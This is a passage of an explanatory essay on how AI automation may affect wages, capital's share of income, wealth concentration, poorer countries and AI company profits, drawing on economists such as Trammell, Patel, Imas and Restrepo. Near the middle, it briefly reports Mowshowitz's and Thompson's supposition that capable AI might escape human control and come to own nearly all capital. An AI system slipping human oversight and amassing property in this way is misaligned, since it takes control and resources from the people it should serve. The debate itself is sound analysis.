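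The Danish data end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than today's AI agents, and Danish unions and labor law differ from American ones. The study is strong evidence that the first wave of chatbots changed little for the average worker in those occupations, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026. The evidence for lost entry-level jobs is better than the evidence for lower pay, but it is still unclear how much of the loss AI caused.

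### Does AI narrow pay gaps among the people who use it?

In early experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, graders rated their work 18% better, and the gap between good and poor writers shrank.

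In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern among more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to beginners.

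AI can also widen gaps when users have to judge its advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

A smaller gap in performance doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in pay. Suppose an expert handles four calls an hour and a beginner two, and AI raises the beginner to three. The beginner might get a raise. But the employer could instead pay the expert less, because more people can now do nearly the same work, or hire fewer beginners, because each one handles more calls. If it hires fewer beginners, pay gaps may shrink among people with jobs, while those who can't find one lose the most. The IESE data on junior hiring fit this pattern better than they fit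 the hopeful reading of the experiments.

Job advertisements suggest a growing advantage for people with AI skills. Esther Smith (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC found jobs asking for such skills paid 62% more. But employers are more likely to list AI skills for technical and senior jobs, which would pay well anyway, so the 62% doesn't measure what an average worker would gain from learning to use a chatbot.

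AI may also affect well-paid workers differently because many of them own shares. Morgan Stanley found that median pay is $97,000 in occupations highly exposed to AI and $46,000 in the least exposed. It calculated that households in the top fifth by income could make up for a 1% loss of labor income if their shares rose by 4%. These households hold $49.8 trillion in stocks and funds, six times their annual earnings from work. The bottom 40% hold $1.7 trillion, slightly less than a year's earnings, so by the same arithmetic their shares would have to rise by about 25%.

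## Would full automation send nearly all income to owners of capital?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy redistribution interrupts it. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can replace people throughout production. They expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital from then on.

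### When more capital earns less

Trammell and Patel imagine a desert in which a small group owns every oasis. Water is scarce, so the owners earn a lot. If one of them digs another oasis, he earns more and the price of water falls slightly. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises. The owners earn less in total than before, and everyone who buys water is better off.

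Whether this happens to capital as a whole depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of renting machines and firms respond by using 20% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 6% more, it is 0.6.

When the elasticity is constant, capital's share of income follows a simple formula:

capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

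elasticity of substitution = 1 / (1 − r)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. If both start at 1, a is capital's starting share of income. Suppose that share is 40% and capital per worker grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.6, r is −0.67 and K^r is 0.215, so capital's share falls to 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.6), or about 13%. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r is 3.16, so the share rises to 1.26 / (1.26 + 0.6), or about 68%.

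The same assumptions also determine wages. The table starts from output of $100 per worker.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before capital grows | 40% | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.6 | 13% | $176 | $154 | $22 |
| 1 | 40% | $251 | $151 | $100 |
| 2 | 68% | $348 | $112 | $236 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | $460 | $60 | $400 |

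With an elasticity of 0.6, the owners of capital do as badly as the owners of the oases. They have ten times as much capital but earn only $22 per worker from it. With an elasticity of 2, their income grows almost sixfold.

### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Piketty's account of history requires an elasticity above 1, because otherwise the savings of the rich would have pushed capital's share down, but most of the evidence points to an elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supported the view, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labor.

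There is also indirect evidence about the elasticity. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. The long effort to save labor therefore suggests that labor has been the scarce input. And if capital could have multiplied without more labor, each improvement in technology should have sped up growth permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

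Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share of income should have risen, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, which may have held down its returns. They also cite Rognlie, who left out housing, allowed for depreciation and changing prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions, as they would with an elasticity below 1. One ambiguous episode in two countries is weak evidence against the many estimates that put the elasticity below 1.

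### What full automation would change

All those estimates come from economies in which people still had to operate the tools. If robots could operate them instead, owners could add tools and robots together, and output would grow in proportion to capital.

A low elasticity in past data is therefore no guarantee for the future. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labor can be complements at any given level of automation, in which case adding more of the same machines lowers capital's share. But machines also take over a growing range of tasks, which raises capital's share. In the long run the second effect is stronger, and capital's share approaches 100%.

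Trammell and Patel's argument requires only that each kind of human work has a machine-made alternative that buyers regard as a fairly close substitute, so it can apply even if robots don't take every job.

For nearly all income to go to owners of capital, capital has to keep growing. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 2, capital's share reaches 87% when capital per worker grows a hundredfold and about 95% when it grows a thousandfold.

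### Would it pay to keep building machines?

Investors might stop adding machines long before that. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. A machine might therefore have to earn at least 33% a year before depreciation, however many machines already exist.

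With an elasticity of 2 and a starting capital share of 40%, the return on each machine falls as machines accumulate, but never below 40% of its starting level. If the return starts at 50% a year, investors stop adding machines when it reaches 33%. By then, capital per worker has grown about fivefold and capital's share of income is 61%. If the return starts at 100%, it never falls below 40%, which is still above the 33% at which investors stop, so they keep adding machines and capital's share approaches 100%.

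Albrecht thinks that Trammell and Patel skip over the case in which capital's share settles at perhaps 50 to 70%. That criticism seems fair, although a capital share of 70% would still cut labor's share to 30%, half its traditional 60%.

Albrecht's 30% figure may overstate the obstacle, though. A chip that loses value because a better one has come out still works, and the same savings now buy more computing power. Albrecht accepts that fast progress has opposing effects, making new machines more useful and old ones obsolete. If progress stopped, obsolescence would stop too, and investors would accept a lower return.

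Saving could also rise as income shifts to owners. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), automation directs a growing share of the economy's saving into building more AI systems. Suppose each $1 of capital produces $1 of output and loses 30 cents of its value each year. The economy then has to save 30% of its output to maintain its capital. If workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%, total saving is only 19% when capital's share of income is 40%. Total saving passes 30% once capital's share exceeds about 71%, and capital can then keep growing. Two economies with the same machines could therefore have very different outcomes, depending on whether capital's share ever passed that level.

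### Can wages rise while labor's share disappears?

With an elasticity of 2, the tenfold increase in capital nearly doubles the wage even though labor's share falls. If machines were perfect substitutes for labor, the wage in the formula would stay at $60, and workers would stop gaining from new capital. Albrecht writes instead that labor would become worthless in that case.

Wages fall if machines that do people's work multiply much faster than the other things that work requires, such as buildings and ordinary equipment. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, the effect of more AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. For a given amount of ordinary capital, more AI lowers labor's share of income if that elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α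 is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is one third, more AI raises the wage while lowering labor's share at any elasticity between 1 and 3.

Suppose AI can replace people perfectly. At first all workers are human and earn $60 each, while ordinary capital earns $30 per person. Then AI workers arrive until there are seven for every person. Eight workers now share the buildings and equipment that one used before, so output per person rises only fourfold, from $90 to $360. Workers of both kinds still get two-thirds of that output, or $240. Divided among eight workers, that is $30 each, half the original human wage.

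If investors then build eight times as much ordinary capital, output reaches $720 per person and the wage returns to $60. People get about 8% of income before and after this investment, so you couldn't tell from the labor share alone whether their wage was $30 or $60.

The supply of land can't grow eightfold, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of global income at only about 5%, excluding the value of urban locations. If that share stayed at 5%, an eightfold increase in everything except human labor and natural resources would leave wages only about 10% lower than if natural resources had also grown eightfold.

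*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a world in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the value of the computing power it would take to reproduce what a person does, while labor's share of income goes to zero. Suppose reproducing everyone's work would take one unit of computing power. People then earn 10% of income if the economy has nine units and 1% if it has 99, at the same wage.

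That wage could be high or low, depending on what computing power can earn in other uses. If it can cure diseases, using it to replace a receptionist could be a waste, and the receptionist might keep both the job and decent pay. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks companies may never automate much of today's work, because future growth doesn't depend on it. But if computing power becomes very cheap compared with food and housing, wages for work it can reproduce also become low compared with those prices.

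Trammell is also fairly hopeful about wages. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), he writes that wages would rise in the most straightforward models, because people would still be relatively better at some things than others and could gain from trading with the owners of machines. But he thinks wages could also fall to zero.

### Would people pay for a human?

Even if machines could do everything, people might still have work if buyers care who does it. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas predicts growth in what he calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. In his interview with Patel, he gave the example of a doctor who leaves most tasks to machines but still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient. If patients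 will pay extra for that, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector.

Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas concludes that people see AI-made work as something anyone could reproduce, however few copies exist. He overstated the result when he told Patel that exclusivity made no difference for AI-made prints.

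In the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), people also valued art more when it was labeled as human-made. They valued AI-labeled work less even when AI had only assisted a human artist. Patients of Imas's doctor might likewise value a visit less if they knew how much of the work a machine had done.

Art experiments can show that people prefer human work at today's prices, but not how much they would spend on it if nearly everything else were cheap.

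Imas's evidence for that is how spending has changed as countries have grown richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and their spending moved to other things. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. Rich households today spend a larger share of their money on dining out, entertainment and education than other households do, so he expects everyone's spending to shift toward these things as AI makes people richer.

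Trammell shows how far such a shift could go in theory. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services can give only 1:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is now the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L is the quantity of human services. Each extra unit of either adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices reflect how much people value one more unit.

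| Machine-made goods per person | Human services per person | Share of spending on machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 1 | 1% |

In the last row, people have ten times as many machine-made goods as in the first, but those goods have become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to services provided by people. If most of the value of those services came from people's work, labor's share of income could approach 100%.

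Computing has followed a milder version of this pattern. According to Patel, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but the economist Chad Jones finds that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling.

### Do new goods keep up the demand for machines?

Trammell doesn't expect machine-made goods in general to shrink as a share of spending in the same way, because machines could make new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. In his formula, ten units of one machine-made good account for 1% of spending. If people instead had one unit each of ten different machine-made goods, each as satisfying as the first, those goods would account for 99%.

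He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero, because people now buy cars and smartphones. Oil's share of the economy also rose as production grew a thousandfold. People had used it mainly in lamps, then found uses for it in cars, planes and plastics.

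A loyal following hasn't protected individual products either. Coca-Cola can limit the supply of its original drink to the quantity that earns the most, but the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as other companies have introduced new sodas. Trammell thinks a preference for human work would be a similarly weak defense. He grants that sport might be an exception, since people would probably rather watch human footballers than robots at any price.

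Live entertainment is still a tiny part of the economy. Fortune (2026) argues that AI makes human moments scarcer and more valuable, citing the record 159 million fans who attended Live Nation's shows in 2025. But the company's worldwide revenue of about $25 billion is less than 0.1% of American GDP. Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of American GDP, and wages are about half of that.

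Imas objects that performers are the wrong example, because education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But people hire teachers and nurses today mainly because no machine can do the whole job, and we don't know how many of those 50 million jobs would still go to people if machines could do them equally well.

Human services also take up customers' time. Trammell expects that many people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't go back to human drivers even if the ride were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human performance means giving up a better alternative, so demand for such performances could fall even among people who can easily afford them.

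Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's study of American spending, which found that richer households spend more of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor. This should have raised labor's share of income as the country grew richer, but the share fell because new technology had a larger effect in capital's favor. Imas takes the spending pattern as evidence that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, and adds that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell replies in a comment on Imas's essay that today's rich can choose only among today's goods. The spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now.

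Imas accepts that labor's share may shrink and argues only that it won't shrink to zero. Trammell expects people's preference for human work to slow the decline but not stop it. He adds that even a sizable labor share might go mostly to a few star entertainers, which would do little for typical workers. The history of new goods so far supports Trammell, but most of those goods still needed human labor somewhere in their production.

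### Would new kinds of human work appear?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, reads history more optimistically in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. As machines took over farming, new kinds of work appeared and paid far better. Thompson cites podcasting, which he and Patel both do for a living, as a job nobody could have imagined a few decades earlier. He expects audiences to keep preferring human hosts, flaws included.

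New work for people could greatly raise labor's share of income. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear, and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulation assumes that people are as productive in the new tasks as in those the machines took over.

That assumption largely held for tractors, which couldn't take the factory jobs that former farm workers moved into. Under full automation, machines could also do the new work as soon as it appeared. New occupations would then help people mainly where customers wanted a person to do the work, as in Imas's relational sector.

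Thompson also doubts that inequality would matter much if machines could meet every material need. But someone with no income can't buy even cheap goods, so his scenario requires everyone to have wages, capital, or transfers, such as those Trammell and Patel would fund with a tax on capital.

He also finds it odd to assume that such capable AI would stay under human control and under present property law. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection more forcefully in *Dos Capital*. He argues that the forecast that today's rich or their heirs will own nearly everything assumes that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions, and that someone enforces their claims indefinitely. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with nearly all of it. Capital's share of income could then approach 100% without making any human elite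 rich.

### What data would tell these cases apart?

The capital share along a product's whole supply chain would show how close we are to full automation. Suppose a nearly automated factory sells a chair for $100. It pays $60 for parts and materials, $10 in wages, and $30 to its owners. Labor gets a quarter of the $40 in value that the factory adds. But if $40 of the $60 goes to the suppliers' workers, labor gets $50 in total, half the price of the chair.

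Trammell's figure of about 50% for American computers and electronics is a capital share of this kind, and he expects some products to reach 100% eventually. A steady rise towards 100% in even a few products would be an early sign that capital was becoming able to reproduce itself.

*A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) combines official statistics on what each American industry buys from the others with statistics on what each pays to workers and to several kinds of capital. A farm does no research of its own, but it buys chemicals from companies that do a lot, so the method counts that research as part of the cost of food.

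They find that the share going to workers without a college degree has fallen steadily in consumption, investment, government spending and exports. That share is still highest in investment, which includes buildings and machines. Making new capital therefore takes a lot of human work, much of it outside the offices where people use AI most.

Their method follows production only within the United States, so it can't divide the cost of an imported chip between foreign workers and foreign owners. It also counts a factory's payments for using a robot as capital income, even if people built the robot. To find out whether machines can reproduce themselves, we would also have to trace the work that goes into building them. *AI industrial takeoff* uses similar tables to calculate how fast capital could reproduce itself if it needed no human labor. Returns could easily exceed Albrecht's 33% if that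 took a year, but not if it took ten.

Even if a supply chain were fully automated, the share of people's income that went to its owners would depend on how buyers responded when the product got cheaper. If the price halves and people buy 50% more, total spending on the product falls by a quarter, but if they buy three times as much, spending rises by half. Researchers would also have to count new products, because people may spend their savings from one automated good on another that didn't exist before.

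Imas told Patel that economists lack this kind of data, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. He would also ask people to choose between versions of a service that differ only in whether a person does a particular task, such as explaining a diagnosis, to see how much extra they would pay for the person. Imas's forecast would look much stronger if that premium held up over the years while the machine version became better and cheaper, and Trammell's would look much stronger if the premium shrank as people got used to the machine.

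## Would ownership of capital become more concentrated?

A high capital share of income makes a small elite rich only if a few people own most of the capital, or come to own it later. If every American owned an equal amount of the country's capital, nobody would be richer than anyone else, even if all income went to capital.

### Houses and shares

Middle-class Americans have much of their wealth in houses, while the richest have most of theirs in companies. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, compared with 0.75 for all American wealth. The richest tenth of households owned 93% of those shares in 2023, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

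Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house is less likely to gain from automation than almost any other asset. It plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich won't bid for ordinary family homes around Kansas City. Land is only a small part of its price, since the median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest pays for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less.

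Suppose share prices triple and house prices don't move. A family with $200,000 of home equity and $50,000 in shares goes from $250,000 to $350,000. A family with a $2 million house and $18 million in shares goes from $20 million to $56 million. The richer family was 80 times as wealthy and is now 160 times as wealthy, although neither bought or sold anything.

They may be too pessimistic about houses. If Imas is right that people will keep paying for human company, homes near other people should hold much of their value. Robots also can't make more land in a popular city. And homeowners keep a place to live, whatever its price. But a house gives them no claim on the profits of automated companies.

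### Saving more and earning more

If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and had no bad luck, inequality would eventually stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 under full automation. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich have historically saved more than other people and earned higher returns, and either difference would keep the gap growing.

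Large fortunes earn higher returns partly because good investing has fixed costs. An adviser who charges $20,000 a year takes 2% of a $1 million fortune but 0.002% of a $1 billion one. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed the difference to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

If a $1 million fortune grows at 5% a year and a $1 billion fortune grows at 8%, with all returns reinvested, they will be worth $4.3 million and $10.1 billion after 30 years. The larger fortune will have gone from 1,000 times the size of the smaller one to about 2,330 times. Differences in saving can also widen the gap. In the last two rows of the table, both owners earn the same rate of return, but the one with the smaller fortune spends half of that return.

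| Case | Smaller fortune grows by | Larger fortune grows by | Ratio after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same return, both reinvest everything | 5% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Larger fortune earns 8% instead of 5% | 5% | 8% | 2,330 |
| 5% return, smaller owner spends half | 2.5% | 5% | 2,060 |
| 30% return, smaller owner spends half | 15% | 30% | 39,600 |

The last row matters because Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%. At such returns, moderate differences in how much families save would produce very large gaps in wealth within a generation. Until full automation, heavy saving by the rich tends to lower returns and raise wages, which limits these gaps.

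Attitudes to risk would matter too. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, people who stake everything each round will soon be ruined, and those who never bet will never grow richer. According to a formula known as the Kelly rule, wealth grows fastest in the long run for people who stake 20% of it each time. If everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly this way would eventually own nearly everything.

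### Growth that small savers can't buy

By Trammell and Patel's figures, private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the rise mainly to technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Outsiders can check a factory's value fairly easily, but a company that publishes enough detail for the public to judge its AI research may give that research away. Large investors can examine the research confidentially, so they will pay more for the company's shares than the public would.

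Their example of a company closed to small savers was xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an American with a 401(k) couldn't. The company has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Anthropic filed to go public in October.

When a company lists its shares, the public can share in its later growth but not in its earlier gains, such as the roughly 43-fold rise in Anthropic's valuation in less than two years. If Anthropic listed at $900 billion and then doubled in value, someone who bought through an index fund would only double their money.

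Trammell sounded less worried about private markets when he talked to Patel in 2026. He said that private companies made up well under 20% of the value of all American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that AI could make it cheaper for listed companies to meet disclosure rules. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

Even so, the private part of the market could matter. If private companies made up a fifth of the market and earned 15% a year while listed ones earned 7%, the whole market would earn 8.6%. A saver with only listed shares would fall behind by 1.6 percentage points a year. In a very unequal economy, companies would also have less reason to list, because small savers would have little money to invest.

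### How automation could make the top heavier

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation changes the distribution of wealth when families keep building and losing fortunes. Every household starts with no wealth, earns a wage and saves. Each year 4.5% of households lose all their savings in a "dissipation shock", such as a business failing or an heir spending everything. At that rate, the average fortune lasts about 22 years, and only about one in a hundred lasts a century. The oldest fortunes are the largest.

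Automation increases the demand for capital. In standard models, people respond by saving more until the return on capital falls back to its old level. In this model, shocks keep wiping out savings, so households hold enough capital only if the return stays higher. That higher return makes the surviving fortunes grow faster.

The basic version comes down to two equations:

r − ρ = pσα

t = (r − ρ) / (pσ) = α

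Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the return at which households would keep their wealth constant, p is the yearly rate of shocks, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. The parameter t measures how concentrated wealth is at the top. The richest fraction q of households owns q^(1 − t) of all wealth, including the value of future wages.

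In this model, a higher capital share makes ownership more concentrated. If the capital share, α, is 20%, the top 0.1% end up with 0.4% of wealth. If it is 50%, they end up with 3%, and if it is 90%, they end up with half. The 90% case goes far beyond the changes that Moll and colleagues studied, but it suggests how ownership might change as an economy approached full automation.

The basic version produces much less inequality than exists, so they add risky investments and fit the model to American incomes in 1980. Then they add enough automation to account for the whole fall in the labor share between 1980 and 2014. In the model, incomes in the poorer half drop by 5 to 10%, while those of the top 0.1% rise by 55%. The value of t for income rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which corresponds to a rise in the top 0.1%'s share of income from about 4% to about 9%. The actual share peaked at 12% in 2007.

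According to a summary of the model for UCL's Stone Centre, automation can account for around three-quarters of the rise in top income inequality. That is true only if automation caused the entire fall in the labor share, and accounting changes, housing and market power may have caused much of it. Top incomes in the model also take far longer to pull away from the rest than the three decades they took in reality, a weakness of most models of this type.

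The claim that returns at the top have risen has better support. Moll and colleagues estimate that wealthy investors' returns have risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s, even though interest on safe bonds has fallen. Cheaper borrowing explains part of the rise. Suppose an investor adds $30 of borrowed money to $100 of her own, about the ratio they estimate for the top 1%, and earns 8% on the total. She keeps $9.20 after paying 4% interest on the loan, or $9.80 if the rate falls to 2%.

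### Luck that lasts

Wealth can become concentrated even if no household starts with an advantage, as long as good and bad returns tend to persist. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives each household its own rate of return, most of which carries over from one year to the next. The richest 1% end up with about 12% of wealth if the typical difference from the average return is 3 percentage points, 24% if it is 5 points, and 39% if it is 7 points. Concentration doesn't grow forever in the simulation because 2% of households die each year and poorer ones replace them.

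In the same simulation, the richest tenth hold about 47% of wealth when the country's own residents own the AI, compared with 44% when foreigners own it. Surprisingly, the richest 1% hold 17% in both cases. This is because, in the simulation, AI profits go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. That assumption rules out founders who have nearly all of their wealth in one AI company, as real founders may.

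Who owns the profits can also affect how much the whole economy gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two sets of assumptions. Automation lowers households' long-run consumption when ownership is concentrated, workers slip into lower-skilled jobs, and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It raises their consumption when ownership is broader, productivity gains are larger, and there is less obsolescence.

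Using recent data, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. The bad case, which is a stress test rather than a forecast, changes several assumptions at once, so comparing the cases can't isolate the effect of ownership. Reversing only the assumption about skills makes a large difference.

### What spreads ownership

Most people without rich parents acquire capital by saving from their wages. Someone who puts $5,000 a year into an index fund that earns 5% has about $332,000 after 30 years. Pension funds do the same for millions of people. Index funds also narrow the gap in returns between small savers and millionaires, because both earn the same percentage in the same fund.

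But index funds also make old fortunes easier to keep. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything partly because, a century ago, it was very hard to invest in the whole economy. A few companies produced most of the later growth, and a family that hadn't invested in them fell behind. Today an heir can keep up with the market without any skill by buying an index fund. If full automation made wages collapse, people without capital would have no money to invest in one.

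New companies also spread ownership. They often grow by taking customers from established ones, and they make founders and early employees rich, so the largest new fortunes don't all go to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to stop once AI systems can found and run companies, because somebody would already own those systems. If the new companies had no employees, none of their shares would go to staff.

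Modest spending and a few children can leave each heir with less than the original fortune within a generation, even if no heir is reckless. Suppose a $1 billion fortune passes to three children after 30 years. If it grows at 8% a year and the family spends nothing, each child gets about $3.4 billion. If the family spends 5% of it each year, it grows at 3% and each child gets about $810 million.

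Today, a person who inherits nothing can still earn a living and save. Under full automation, what people owned would depend almost entirely on what their parents left them. Trammell and Patel think a family that spent its capital could probably never get it back. They expect more people to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the principal. American foundations must usually spend about 5% of their assets a year, which keeps them from growing if they earn 5% but would barely slow their growth if they earned 30%.

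Imas is less convinced that fortunes would keep accumulating. He told Patel that the great industrialists wanted admiration as well as money, and ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but their heirs or foundations spent the money. A few such people might be enough for fortunes to keep growing, if they lived much longer or found a way to stop their heirs from spending the money.

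In the basic model of Moll and colleagues, making fortunes last longer wouldn't by itself concentrate more wealth at the top. Families would lose their savings less often, but the extra capital would lower returns, so each fortune would grow more slowly. Under full automation, returns might not fall in this way, and longer-lasting fortunes would then do much more to concentrate wealth.

### Rich and poor countries

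For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Many of their workers produce little because they lack modern equipment and methods, so importing that equipment and those methods can raise output quickly. Suppose a rich country has ten times the income per person of a poor one. If the rich country grows at 2% a year and the poor one at 5%, the ratio of their incomes falls to about 2.3 in 50 years. Under full automation, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Each country's income would depend on the capital it owned, and the ratio could stay near ten.

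Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could halt or reverse this catching up well before then. Many developing countries sell goods that depend on cheap labor or natural resources, and AI may reduce the demand for both. Suppose a country exports 100,000 shirts to pay for one machine. If automated factories elsewhere halve the price of shirts, it has to export 200,000. That country may be poorer even though the world as a whole is richer.

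A government can tax the winners within its borders and compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz also expected digital technology to favor a few very large companies in powerful countries. They thought China might be among the winners because its economy had already moved beyond its dependence on cheap labor.

Natural resources would be a poor substitute for wages. Only about 5% of global income comes from them, so the poorest countries would get no more than that even if they owned all the world's resources. Often they don't even own all the resources within their borders. In South Africa, for example, foreigners own about half, according to Trammell and Patel.

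Ownership of AI hardware is already highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI, a research group, could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. AI hardware is also concentrated by country. Human Progress quotes an earlier Epoch study in which the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers covered and China had 15%. The two countries also account for nearly all the computing power used to train the most advanced models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch's data. A large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

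These figures are incomplete. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China. It also counts chips by owner rather than location, and an American company may put its chips in another country.

Countries that don't own AI companies can still compete to host their data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how quickly a data center can open matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year earlier. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest. A host country can earn money from construction, electricity and taxes, but the profits from the chips go to the companies that own them.

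A country that only buys AI could gradually lose ownership of its other capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country like Britain that pays about 13% of its output each year to a foreign AI owner. The owner uses the money to buy British assets and eventually holds about 70% of the country's capital. In the main version of the model, foreigners can't spend their profits on British goods. If they could, they would buy fewer assets. The payments also stay at a roughly constant share of output. If that share grew as automation spread, the foreign owner could end up with almost all of the country's capital. But competition among AI companies could make the payments much smaller.

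People in poor countries can own part of the AI industry by buying shares in it. Trammell told Patel that these countries should start investing in the global economy now, through national funds or by helping their citizens buy shares. At a return of 30% a year, $500 would grow to about $6,900 in ten years. Patel doubted that an American stock index would be enough, because much of the growth might go to private companies or to foreign suppliers such as the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix.

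The larger obstacle is that poor countries have little to invest. Buying $500 of shares for each of Nigeria's roughly 230 million people would cost $115 billion, a large part of what the country produces in a year.

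## Would AI companies keep the value or pass it on to users?

Owning an AI company makes people rich only if the company keeps much of the value it creates, and past innovators have kept very little. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001, American innovators captured about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

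### How Nordhaus reached 2%

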